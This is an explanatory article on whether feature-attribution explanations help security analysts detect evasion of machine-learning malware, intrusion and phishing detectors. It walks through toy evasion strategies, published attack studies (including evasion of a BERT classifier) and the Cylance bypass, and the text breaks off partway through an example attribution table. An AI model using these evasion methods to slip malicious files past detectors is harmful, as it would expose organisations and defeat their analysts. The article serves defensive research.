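# Whether explanations help security analysts notice that a detector is being evaded

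## Detectors, evasion and feature attributions

Organisations receive far more files, network connections and emails than people could inspect, so they use machine learning to find the dangerous ones. A detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark an input as malicious or benign. Many detectors come with another program that lists the features that contributed most to each decision. Researchers call these lists explanations. Explanations are common in machine learning generally, but in security some of the people who supply inputs want the detector to misclassify those inputs.

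When an attacker disguises a malicious file well enough to get a benign label, the explanation may attribute that label to features that have little to do with whether a file is dangerous. An experienced analyst might find that odd, but there is little direct evidence on whether analysts do notice. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found user studies in only 14% of cases in *SoK*, their survey of explainable machine learning in security.

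### From input to verdict

A detector converts its input into features, which are numbers that describe the input. It then computes a single score from the features, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The detector labels the input malicious if the score passes a threshold set by the operator, and benign otherwise.

The public malware dataset *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 3.2 million files, each represented as a vector of 2,568 numbers. Some of these numbers record how often each byte value occurs in the file. Others record whether the file contains any of 76 strings or text patterns that may hint at its behaviour, whether its digital signature is self-signed, or which warnings a standard parser raised when reading it. The team used these vectors to train a model that adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees. With the threshold set so that 1%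 of benign files triggered a false alarm, the model caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so the model raised about 3,000 false alarms and missed about 16,700 malicious files. A lower threshold would catch more malware but raise more false alarms.

Network detectors use properties of traffic such as source and destination addresses, protocol, packet length and payload. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) give the example of a port scan in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title. In a port scan, an attacker tries many of a machine's network ports to find an open one. Bhusal and colleagues would trust the detector's decision if it rested on a high number of short connections with few successful logins, because someone who knows the attack would recognise that pattern as a port scan. A phishing detector might count the links in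 an email, check whether a link's visible text names a different site from the one it opens, look up the age of the sender's domain, and search for phrases that press the reader to act immediately.

A malicious verdict usually becomes an alert for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and decides which need a response. An analyst checks the machine, user and addresses involved against other logs, then may close the alert as a false alarm, pass it to a more senior colleague, or act on it directly, for example by cutting the machine off from the network. Much of this work is looking for indicators, which are properties that analysts already associate with malicious activity, such as an address used in earlier attacks or a program that starts encrypting every document it can reach.

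Features and indicators only partly overlap. An analyst can weigh a feature such as a self-signed certificate on a program supposedly from a large software company. The frequency of a particular byte value is also a feature, but few analysts would have any view on what it should be.

### Evasion

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign, while the input still does its harm. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns something false, for instance that any file with a certain hidden marker is safe. The US standards agency NIST separates evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, according to the OECD's summary of it. The distinction matters to someone reading explanations because poisoning leaves a fault in the model that can affect many inputs, whereas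 an evasive input exploits a model that may work well on nearly everything else.

Evasion is difficult because the altered input must still do its harm. In the simplest mathematical model, the attacker looks for a change to the feature vector that pushes the score below the threshold, but a real attacker needs a working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that for software there is generally no way to compute a file from a desired list of features. The attacker has to alter the file itself and see how the features change. The attacker also has to avoid some changes. Adding a function call that does nothing is often safe, for example, but removing a call may break the program.

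Pierazzi and colleagues sort the limits on an attacker into four kinds:

- the changes that the attacker is able to make
- the behaviour that must survive them
- the plausibility of the result when a person inspects it
- its resistance to simple clean-up, such as a tool that strips out dead code

They use a set of tests to define whether a program's behaviour survives alteration, because no general procedure can establish that two programs behave identically. For example, the altered program might have to produce the same output as the original on the same test input. Their plausibility requirement is that the file itself look ordinary to an analyst. It does not require the detector's explanation to look ordinary, and the idea of catching evasion through explanations depends on that omission.

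Malware that detectors missed is easy to find, but it is harder to establish that someone designed it to be missed. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file. The EMBER2024 model also struggled with these files, scoring 0.57 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a 0-to-1 measure of how well it ranks malicious files above benign ones. It scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, mixed with the same benign files, so unfamiliar families probably do not account for all of the difficulty. The dataset does not record which of the 6,315 files an attacker deliberately shaped to evade detection, and some may have been missed for other reasons.

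### What an attribution is

An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it pushed the detector's score up or down on one input. Here a positive number means a push towards "malicious". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main methods, stress that these numbers have no meaning without a baseline, the reference input or data against which the method measures a feature's effect. For example, saying that a link raised an email's score means comparing that score with what it would have been with something else in the link's place. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average of the training data, or a sample of real inputs. A black picture is a natural neutral choice for an image classifier, but it is much less obvious what a neutral executable file would be.

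The simplest case is a linear detector, whose score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, value $x_i$ and baseline value $x'_i$, its attribution is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Suppose a detector adds 0.2 to an email's score for each link to an unfamiliar site. If the baseline is one such link, an email with three gets an attribution of 0.4 for that feature. If the baseline is three, the same email gets an attribution of zero, although neither the email nor the detector has changed.

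Most detectors are not linear, and the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. The usual way of dividing up such joint effects comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share a payoff among players who earned it together. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ count as present and the rest stand at their baseline. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

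$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. The formula therefore gives the average change from adding feature $i$ over all possible orderings.

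Suppose a phishing detector uses two features. Feature A is a link whose text names a different site from the one it opens, and feature B is a sender's domain registered yesterday. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, so there are only two to average.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
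| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The attributions are 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, which sum to 0.8, the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Alone, A would add 0.5 and B would add 0.2. The other 0.1 appears only when both features are present, and the formula gives half of it to each. The attributions explain the score but not the verdict, because the formula does not use the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, A alone would produce a malicious verdict and B alone would not, but the attributions do not show this.

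### The main methods

SHAP is a family of methods that apply Shapley values to machine-learning models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took $v(S)$ to be the model's expected score given the features in $S$, so the attributions account for the difference between the average score and the actual one. They proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values guarantee that the effects add up to this difference, that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes the feature matter more.

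Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because the formula runs over every subset of the features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and an EMBER2024 vector has 2,568. General versions of SHAP therefore work from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and colleagues developed a much faster version for tree ensembles, the type of model in EMBER2024, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). SHAP also has trouble with features that depend on one another, which are common in security data.

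*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the detector's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by randomly switching parts of it off, collects the detector's score for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights serve as the attributions, and a cap on the number of features keeps the list short enough to read.

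The gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score would change if the feature moved slightly. It understates a feature's importance where the score has levelled off. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the score is $1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.993, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so the only feature behind the score looks almost irrelevant.

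Integrated gradients repair this by following the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution as

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the score. In the example above this gives 0.993, the entire change. The method needs a score that varies smoothly enough to have useful gradients, so it suits neural networks and not tree ensembles, whose scores move in jumps.

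### Which attributions add up

Attributions are additive when their sum equals the difference between the score on the input and the score at the baseline. SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all have this property. The last two pass the score backwards through a neural network layer by layer. Plain gradients are not additive, and multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature helps only if the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings can break additivity, but that weighting the altered copies in a particular way makes the same regression return Shapley values, which are additive.

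Even with an additive method, the attributions may not match the score on the analyst's screen. Software often computes them for the classifier's raw score, before converting it into a probability, and they add up only on the raw scale.

Additivity also doesn't determine how the total is split among the features. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature is attributed one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first is attributed nothing and the second everything. Both sets of attributions correctly sum to 1, so an analyst cannot use the sum to tell whether the baseline suited the question.

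An analyst normally doesn't see the whole sum either. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) describe the typical use as an expert reading the ten features with the highest values. For an EMBER2024 file, that would leave out 2,558 others. In one of their examples, a neural network classed an Android app as benign, and the gradient method picked out the touchscreen, the entry that puts an app in the phone's launcher menu, and the permission to use the internet. Millions of harmless apps have these features, but a malicious app can have them too. Can an analyst tell from such a list that an attacker has fooled the detector?

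## How an evasive input changes the attributions

That depends on how the attacker lowered the score. A detector small enough to work out by hand makes the differences easy to see.

Suppose a detector checks programs for properties that are either present (1) or absent (0). Every program starts at −1.5, a constant called the bias, and each property present adds a fixed weight. The detector labels a program malicious if the total is above 0. Three of the properties are indicators: contacting an address known from earlier attacks adds 2.0, encrypting documents in bulk adds 1.5, and switching off system recovery adds 1.0. A program with all three scores −1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.0, so the detector labels it malicious.

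With a baseline program that has no properties, each property's attribution is its weight if the program being classified has it and zero if it doesn't. This is a toy example, but the Android malware detector Drebin works the same way with more than a million yes-or-no features (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020, *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*). It adds up the weights of the features present in an app and explains its verdict by listing those with the largest weights.

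### Three ways past the toy detector

An attacker who wants a benign verdict has to remove at least 3.0 from the score. Here are three ways to do it.

| Program | What the attacker changes | Attributions other than zero | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | +2.0, +1.5, +1.0 | 3.0 | Malicious |
| Case 1 | Adds 4 harmless features | +2.0, +1.5, +1.0 and four of −0.9 | −0.6 | Benign |
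| Case 2 | Hides the first two indicators | +1.0 | −0.5 | Benign |
| Case 3 | Adds 36 harmless features | +2.0, +1.5, +1.0 and 36 of −0.1 | −0.6 | Benign |

In Case 1 the attacker leaves the malicious part unchanged and adds harmless features, for example a help menu, a licence text, a print function and a spell checker. Each has a weight of −0.9 because it was common among the benign programs in the training data. The first three lower the score to 0.3, which is still classified as malicious, and the fourth lowers it to −0.6, which is classified as benign. All three indicators keep their positive attributions, and only the added features have negative ones. Anyone who knows malware would object that a program that encrypts every document it finds is not benign just because it includes a spell checker.

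Whether the analyst can raise that objection depends on which attributions the display shows. A list of the ten largest includes all seven. A list of the top three contains only the indicators, which contradict the benign verdict shown beside them. If the software lists only features that support the verdict, the analyst sees the four harmless additions but not the three indicators. Adding up the attributions can also mislead. The seven sum to +0.9, but that is the change from the baseline score of −1.5, so someone who forgets to include the baseline will conclude that the program should have been labelled malicious.

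In case 2, the attacker disguises the network address and the encryption so that the detector registers neither, and the list of attributions shrinks to one item, +1.0 for switching off system recovery. A harmless disk utility might also switch off system recovery and so have the same feature vector. Any method that computes attributions from the features and the model alone must then give both programs the same attributions, apart from random variation. Even an analyst who is expert at reading the list would need evidence from outside the detector to tell the programs apart.

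Using the training average as the baseline doesn't help an analyst find the hidden indicators. If a tenth of the training programs contact a known bad address, the missing address gets an attribution of 2.0 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2, but it gets the same value in every program that doesn't contact such an address. Using the original malware as the baseline would give −2.0 and −1.5 for the two hidden indicators, which shows exactly what the attacker did. But to choose that baseline, the analyst must already suspect that the program is a disguised version of that malware. Plain gradients don't help either, because the gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights, which is the same for every program regardless of its features.

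In Case 3 the attacker again adds harmless features, but each has a weight of only −0.1, so it takes 30 of them to bring the score to zero. With 36 the score is −0.6, the same as in Case 1. A top-ten list now holds the three indicators and seven of the additions. The bias plus the ten listed items is

$$-1.5 + 4.5 - 0.7 = 2.3$$

which would make the program clearly malicious. The missing −2.9 comes from 29 features that didn't make the list. An analyst who has the bias and the true score can find this gap by subtraction. Without them, the list looks like a good explanation of the opposite verdict, and the analyst may reasonably suspect a fault in the explanation software before suspecting an attack. A program that compares whole attribution vectors might pick up the change even when a person reading ten lines cannot.

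Cases 1 and 3 are safer for the attacker than Case 2 because additions are less likely to break the malware. Melis and colleagues note that extra permissions in an Android app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, do not affect what the app already does. An attacker can also add code that never runs, but a defender can ignore any feature that comes only from such code.

### Do real attributions follow the changes?

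The toy example generously assumes that every feature the attacker adds lowers the score and that the explanation method recovers each weight exactly. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, measured what happens without these assumptions. They altered the feature vectors of malicious Windows programs step by step until a detector classified them as benign, then computed LIME attributions for the altered versions and checked whether the changed features were the ones pushing towards "benign".

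They used two datasets. For the first, they ran 40,000 programs, half of them malicious, in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behaviour. This gave 1,549 yes-or-no features for the system functions each program called, the files it touched and the code libraries it loaded. The second was EMBER, the predecessor of the EMBER2024 dataset, with 2,351 features read from each file without running it. The attack worked without knowledge of the model's internals. On the sandbox data, it could add behaviours but not remove them.

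| Detector | Features | Evasive samples in which most changes pushed towards benign | Average share of changes that pushed towards malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Behaviour | 35% | 39% |
| Neural network | Behaviour | 35% | 33% |
| Random forest | Behaviour | 36% | 61% |
| Extra trees | Behaviour | 33% | 55% |
| Decision tree | Behaviour | 67% | 38% |
| Boosted trees | File contents | 95% | 7% |
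| Deep neural network | File contents | 97% | 5% |

With an eighth model, which recognised handwritten digits, the averages were 55% and 36%. So for nearly half of the evasive samples, the explanation did not trace the wrong verdict to most of the attacker's changes.

The logistic regression row is the most surprising, because logistic regression is linear, like the toy detector. But the attack chose features without knowing their weights, so it also added some that had no effect or raised the score. Suppose an attacker adds four features to the toy program, one that contributes −4.0 and three that contribute +0.1 each. The score falls to −0.7, although only one of the four additions lowered it. Amich and Eshete's measure counts changes regardless of their size, so it would class this sample as weakly correlated, but an analyst would still find the −4.0 feature at the top of the list. The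 low percentages for behavioural features are therefore less discouraging than they look.

A second experiment partly supports this reading. Amich and Eshete used explanations to guide the attack, changing only features that pushed towards the correct label. For logistic regression, the share of samples in which most changes pushed towards benign rose from 35% to 96%, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from 22% to zero. So a more efficient attack can also leave a clearer trace, much as in Case 1. However, some of the increase comes from the experiment's design, because Amich and Eshete used explanations both to select the changes and to assess them. For the random forest, the share reached only 49%. They suggest that LIME's linear approximation suits a forest badly.

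The high figures for file contents also need care, because they come from editing lists of feature values without building working programs to match. Adding text to a real file changes its size, byte frequencies and string counts at once, whether or not each change helps evade the detector. Even if the attributions follow the changes, the changed features may be byte frequencies, which could appear in the explanation without looking odd to an analyst.

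A trace of this kind also doesn't prove that the evasion worked. Amich and Eshete found that the detectors still caught some altered programs, even though most of the changes pushed the score towards benign. The toy program with three harmless additions is an example of this, with a score of 0.3.

### When the original features share the credit

When a detector is not linear, camouflage can also change the attributions of features that the attacker never touched.

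Lu and Thing (2021) encountered this with Android apps in *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* They trained two detectors, a support vector machine (SVM) and the language model BERT, to classify an app from its features written out as text. They then took 200 malicious apps from the Drebin dataset and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates its best attempts, to find extra permissions that would make the detectors classify the apps as benign. The search produced 29,821 evasive versions. Lu and Thing sampled about 500 for each detector, spread evenly from barely benign to confidently benign.

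The researchers explained the verdicts with their own method. It scales each feature down in small steps, records how the score changes, and solves for attributions with the mathematics investors use to balance a portfolio. A positive value means the feature mattered to the benign verdict, and they interpret a negative value as meaning only that the feature's effect was negligible. For BERT, they explained a second SVM trained to copy BERT's verdicts.

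More than a fifth of the added permissions got positive values in over 99% of the samples, but more than half did in only 31% of the samples for the SVM and 34% for BERT. The explanations would therefore usually have marked some of the added permissions as relevant, and less often most of them. Some may be enough, since a single absurd reason can make an analyst doubt the result. The percentages don't account for the size of the values, so it's unclear how often an added permission would have reached the top of a list ranked by value.

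Some of the apps' original features also got positive values, meaning that they counted towards a benign verdict. Lu and Thing attribute this to features acting together. The toy detector can show the same effect. Encrypting many documents is suspicious in most programs but normal in backup software, so suppose the detector subtracts 4.0 when a program both encrypts documents and has a backup schedule. The attacker adds a backup schedule, and the score drops from 3.0 to −1.0. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving −2.0 to each feature, so the value for encryption falls from 1.5 to −0.5. One of the strongest indicators now counts towards a benign verdict, although the program encrypts documents exactly as before. An analyst might find this odd, or might accept that the program looks like backup software.

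When Lu and Thing took the extra permissions from malicious apps instead of benign ones, the share of samples in which more than half of these permissions got positive values rose to 68% for the SVM and 64% for BERT. Permissions typical of malware were helping malware pass as benign. This seems a more obvious mismatch than a help menu, because the reasons listed for the benign verdict are permissions an analyst may associate with attacks.

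The attributions also varied with how far the attack pushed a sample past the classification threshold. Among samples that the SVM scored as more than 90% likely to be benign, all had over 40% of their added permissions marked as relevant. Among those it scored between 50% and 60%, 28% to 45% did, depending on how many permissions the attack had added. The pattern for BERT was less regular. An attacker only needs to cross the threshold, so the clearest traces may come from attacks that go further than necessary.

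### Missed attacks with plausible explanations

Case 2 suggests that the explanation of a missed attack can look sensible. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, give an example from network traffic, although the attacks they studied were not disguised. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to sort connections into normal traffic, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a machine with requests) and probes. The linear classifier labelled 93.6% of the test records correctly, and the neural network 95.5%.

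For each error, Marino and colleagues computed the smallest change to the features that would have produced the right label, and used the difference between the real record and the corrected one as the explanation. Denial-of-service attacks that the models mistook for normal traffic had, on average, fewer connection errors and more successful logins than their corrected versions, and both are features of normal traffic. Marino and colleagues count the result as a success because the explanations agree with expert knowledge. That agreement is useful for debugging the model, but it is a problem for an analyst trying to catch a missed attack. The attack looked normal on the features that both the model and the expert rely on, so the explanation gives the expert no reason to question the label.

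This method also needs the correct label, which an engineer reviewing known errors has but an analyst looking at a benign verdict doesn't. For a linear classifier, the smallest correction follows the differences between the model's weights, so it has roughly the same proportions for every missed attack of a given type and reveals more about the model than about the particular attack.

Hiding features can also move the attributions to parts of a file that the attacker left alone. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod and Conti (2025) studied a neural network that turns a program's bytes into a greyscale picture and sorts malware into 15 families. They packed samples with UPX, a common tool that compresses a program and unpacks it when it runs. Separately, they replaced individual instructions with equivalent ones. Malware authors use both disguises, but the network does not separate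 malicious files from benign ones, so its errors are not evasion in the strict sense.

Replacing instructions lowered the network's precision, the share of its family labels that were right, only from 93.4% to 93.2%, and the heatmaps marking the influential parts of the picture hardly changed. Packing cut precision to 39.5% and shifted the heatmaps from the top of the picture, where a Windows file keeps its header, towards the bottom. The network was relying on data attached to the end of the file. Brosolo and colleagues explain that UPX, the packer, copies any such data unchanged but rewrites the header and most of the rest.

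In Case 1, the attacker's additions dominate the benign side of the explanation. With packing, the emphasis moves away from what the attacker altered, so an analyst who assumes the attacker tampered with the highlighted region would look in the wrong place. The shift does not prove an attack either, because packing with UPX is not inherently malicious. Adding packed and altered samples to the training data brought precision on packed files back up to 63.5%.

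Most of these measurements are several years old. Lu and Thing took their apps from a collection that ended in 2012, and Marino and colleagues used network records derived from a 1999 dataset. The arithmetic of the three cases still holds, but the percentages are specific to the detectors and data that produced them.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber disclosed that they could get known malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built on a neural network. SecurityWeek reported that the product appeared to give special treatment to files from a particular video game. When the researchers attached harmless text from the game to malicious files, leaving the malware itself unchanged, the detector usually classified them as benign.

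Estimates of how often this worked differ. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers reported success with all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in the vendor's internal tests as 50%. This advisory, from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that tracks software flaws, says an attacker would need little effort.

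The case looks a lot like Case 1, in that a small group of features unrelated to what the program does outweighed all the detector's evidence against it. The product had some unusual design choices meant to recognise known good software, but the CERT Coordination Center treats its over-reliance on specific details as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning. Attributions for one of the altered files would probably have ranked the game's text among the top reasons for the benign verdict. An analyst would find that absurd in a banking trojan but unremarkable in a genuine file from the game, so the analyst would also have to know what the file was supposed to be.

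BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, announced a fix in three parts. It added controls to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, strengthened the model to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight", and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company began sending the fix to customers within days. It disputed that the flaw was universal. In *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the company describes a technique that got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and says it asked the testing firm SE Labs to check the fix.

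The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text the researchers had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and it advised customers not to rely on this one layer of detection. The toy example supports that caution, because a check for overweight features would catch four additions of −0.9 more easily than 36 of −0.1.

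### Evenness, and what it does to a short list

Spreading a detector's reliance over many features is a well-known defence. If the largest weight available to the attacker in the toy is −0.1 instead of −0.9, the attacker needs 30 additions instead of four. Melis and colleagues tested whether attributions can identify detectors that have this protection. One of their two measures of evenness, for an input with $m$ attributions, is

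$$E=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\max_i|\phi_i|}$$

$E$ equals 1 when all the attributions are the same size and $1/m$ when a single feature receives all the attribution. The original toy program has $E = 4.5/(3 \times 2.0) = 0.75$. If each indicator were worth 1.5, the score would still be 3.0 and $E$ would be 1.

They trained five detectors on Drebin's features, using two large collections of Android apps, one from 2010 to 2012 and the other from 2014 to 2016. One detector was Sec-SVM, a linear detector whose training caps every weight. They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of its workings by adding features to 1,000 malicious apps, and compared how evenly each app's attributions were spread with how well the detector withstood the attack on that app.

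Detectors with more even attributions tended to be harder to evade, but the strength of this correlation depended on the data. With integrated gradients, or with gradients multiplied by feature values, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.91 on the older apps and from 0.10 to 0.88 on the newer ones. Ridge regression, one of the linear detectors, had the weakest correlations. Plain gradients were unreliable. Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware in ordinary use, but fooling it took more than 20 added features on average.

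Two examples show how what an analyst can read from an explanation depends on how evenly attribution is spread across features. The percentages are the share of the total absolute attribution that the ten listed features account for. SVM-RBF is a nonlinear detector without capped weights.

| Malicious app | Detector | Share covered by the top ten | Additions needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | SVM-RBF | 62% | 6 |
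| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 34% | 31 |
| Plankton | SVM-RBF | 13% | 31 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 9% | 39 |

FakeInstaller sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and both detectors gave high attributions to features for sending messages and reading the phone's network operator. For the Plankton app, Sec-SVM gave each of the ten listed features 0.93% of the total attribution, so their ranking was not meaningful, and over 90% went to features not listed.

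These attributions are for the apps before any attack, when both detectors still classified them correctly, and Melis and colleagues did not study whether analysts could spot the evasive versions. The toy example suggests that spotting them would be harder when the weights are capped, because the cap makes Case 1 impossible and leaves the attacker with Case 3, which is harder to carry out but puts most of the evidence below the tenth line. A team that picks the more robust detector may therefore reduce the chance that a person notices when an attack succeeds.

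Part of that loss comes from listing features one at a time. Additive attributions can also be summed by group. If the 36 harmless features in Case 3 all concerned the program's menus and help texts, their combined attribution would appear as −3.6, larger in magnitude than that of any indicator, and the analyst could again ask why a program's menus should decide whether it is malware.

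## When an analyst sees the explanation, and how a mismatch is checked

An analyst can question an explanation only after opening it, and a successful evasion gives nobody a reason to open it. The detector labels the file benign, so the SOC gets no alert and nobody looks at the file.

Some explanation software explains only what the detector flags. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector that scores each event on a computer by how unexpected it is. KAIROS totals the scores over 15-minute windows and raises an alert if a series of related windows passes a threshold. The explanation software starts only after an alert, when it picks out the 25 most unexpected events in each window. If an attacker stays under the threshold, the analyst sees no explanation. In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) defined the explanation of a benign verdict as empty. They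 argue that harmless and malicious programs share many ordinary functions, so an account of what looked normal would reveal little about risk.

Even when a detector flags something as malicious, an analyst may not read the alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe filters that drop alerts before an analyst sees them, and overloaded analysts who skim by severity or suppress whole types of alert. In one large SOC, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

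### How someone comes to read a benign verdict

An analyst may want an explanation when one detector flags a file and another passes it. But some detectors disagree so often that the analyst learns very little from a disagreement. *MalTool* (2026) compares services that scan add-on tools for AI agents. On a set of harmless tools, VirusTotal flagged none, while two other services typically flagged between 30% and over 50%. A team that used all three would spend most of its time on false alarms. There is also no disagreement to prompt the analyst when every detector misses the same file, as happened at first with the 6,315 files that Joyce and colleagues collected.

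Scores near the threshold also prompt analysts to look at a case. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares web pages with the sites of well-known brands. It blocks pages when it is confident that they imitate a brand, treats them as benign when its confidence is low, and queues those in between for security staff to inspect. The company gave the researchers hundreds of pages from this middle range that its analysts had confirmed as phishing, so the queue does catch real evasion. However, it can't catch attacks that score well below the threshold. Evasion is also frequent, with one security company cited in the paper counting over 9,000 cases in one month.

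The queue may also over-represent cases where an explanation helps least. For one of Lu and Thing's detectors, explanations were least likely to pick out the attacker's additions when a sample's score was just past the threshold.

A team could also review benign verdicts at random. This would reach attacks that the detector confidently labeled benign, but it would take a lot of work. If one file in a hundred were malicious, a reviewer sampling benign verdicts from the EMBER2024 detector would read about 1,800 explanations for every missed attack. Threat hunting, in which analysts search for attacks that raised no alert, is more selective. Ndichu and colleagues describe it as work for the most senior tier of SOC analysts. How often teams do random reviews or threat hunting is much less clear than how often they handle alerts.

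Finally, someone may re-examine a benign verdict after a breach or a user's complaint, but users don't report everything. The detector described in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) looks for phishing sent from hijacked accounts, and it found 49 incidents that no user had reported.

In a breach investigation, a hunt or a disagreement between detectors, the analyst already has another reason for suspicion, so the explanation can only add to it or help show what went wrong. An odd explanation could be the first clue in a random review, and perhaps in a queue of borderline cases.

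### What an odd explanation is evidence of

A detector's verdict can be right or wrong whether its explanation is plausible or implausible. The analyst can see whether the explanation is plausible, but has to work out whether the verdict is right.

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | The detector used evidence an expert would use | The detector learned a shortcut, the feature is odd but sound, or the attribution is faulty |
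| Wrong verdict | The attacker hid the indicators, or a harmless input has them too | The attacker added irrelevant features, or the detector made an ordinary mistake |

A detector can easily reach the right verdict and still have an implausible explanation. In one experiment in *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), all the benign programs were unpacked and all the malware was packed. The classifiers told them apart by compiler traces and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, instead of by anything harmful. Other features look strange but are sound. GrammaTech (2026), a software analysis company, found that how well a tool can turn a file back into assembly code is a sign of malware. The attribution can also be wrong. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that one version of SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses if it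 is correlated with one the model does use.

A wrong verdict can come with a sensible explanation. *MalGuard* (2025) presents a detector for malicious packages in PyPI, the public library of Python software. Three harmless packages that it flagged each called several functions on its list of sensitive ones, and many analysts would accept that as a reason. When a detector wrongly calls malware benign, the explanation may contain almost nothing. The malware that the detector in *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) missed included tiny downloaders and programs that run only in memory, and the memory-only programs gave it very few features to work with.

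A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right, and people may give it too much weight. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested question-answering software and found that plausible explanations of wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of users' errors.

An implausible explanation is evidence of an error only to the extent that it appears more often with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Treating it as proof can also lead analysts to reject correct verdicts. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that grade answers. Attaching a mismatched explanation raised the share of correct answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. Human analysts may react differently, but if they reacted the same way, a SOC would discard many correct verdicts.

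Benign verdicts are especially hard to judge this way, because most harmless files have no particular feature that makes them harmless. An expert mainly expects signs of malware to be absent, and a list of ten features is a poor way to show that.

### Checking one file

Suppose a threat hunter finds a program that calls itself a PDF converter on a computer that has been sending out unusual amounts of data. The detector looked only at the file's contents and labelled it benign. Its raw score is −2.6, the threshold is 0 and the baseline score is −0.5. The software lists eight attributions:

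| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Command that deletes backup copies | +1.6 |
| Instruction to start the program at every login | +1.1 |
| Compressed section | +0.7 |
| Menu text in 14 languages | −1.4 |
| Icons | −1.1 |
| Spaces as a share of all bytes | −0.9 |
| Licence text | −0.7 |
| Product version details | −0.5 |

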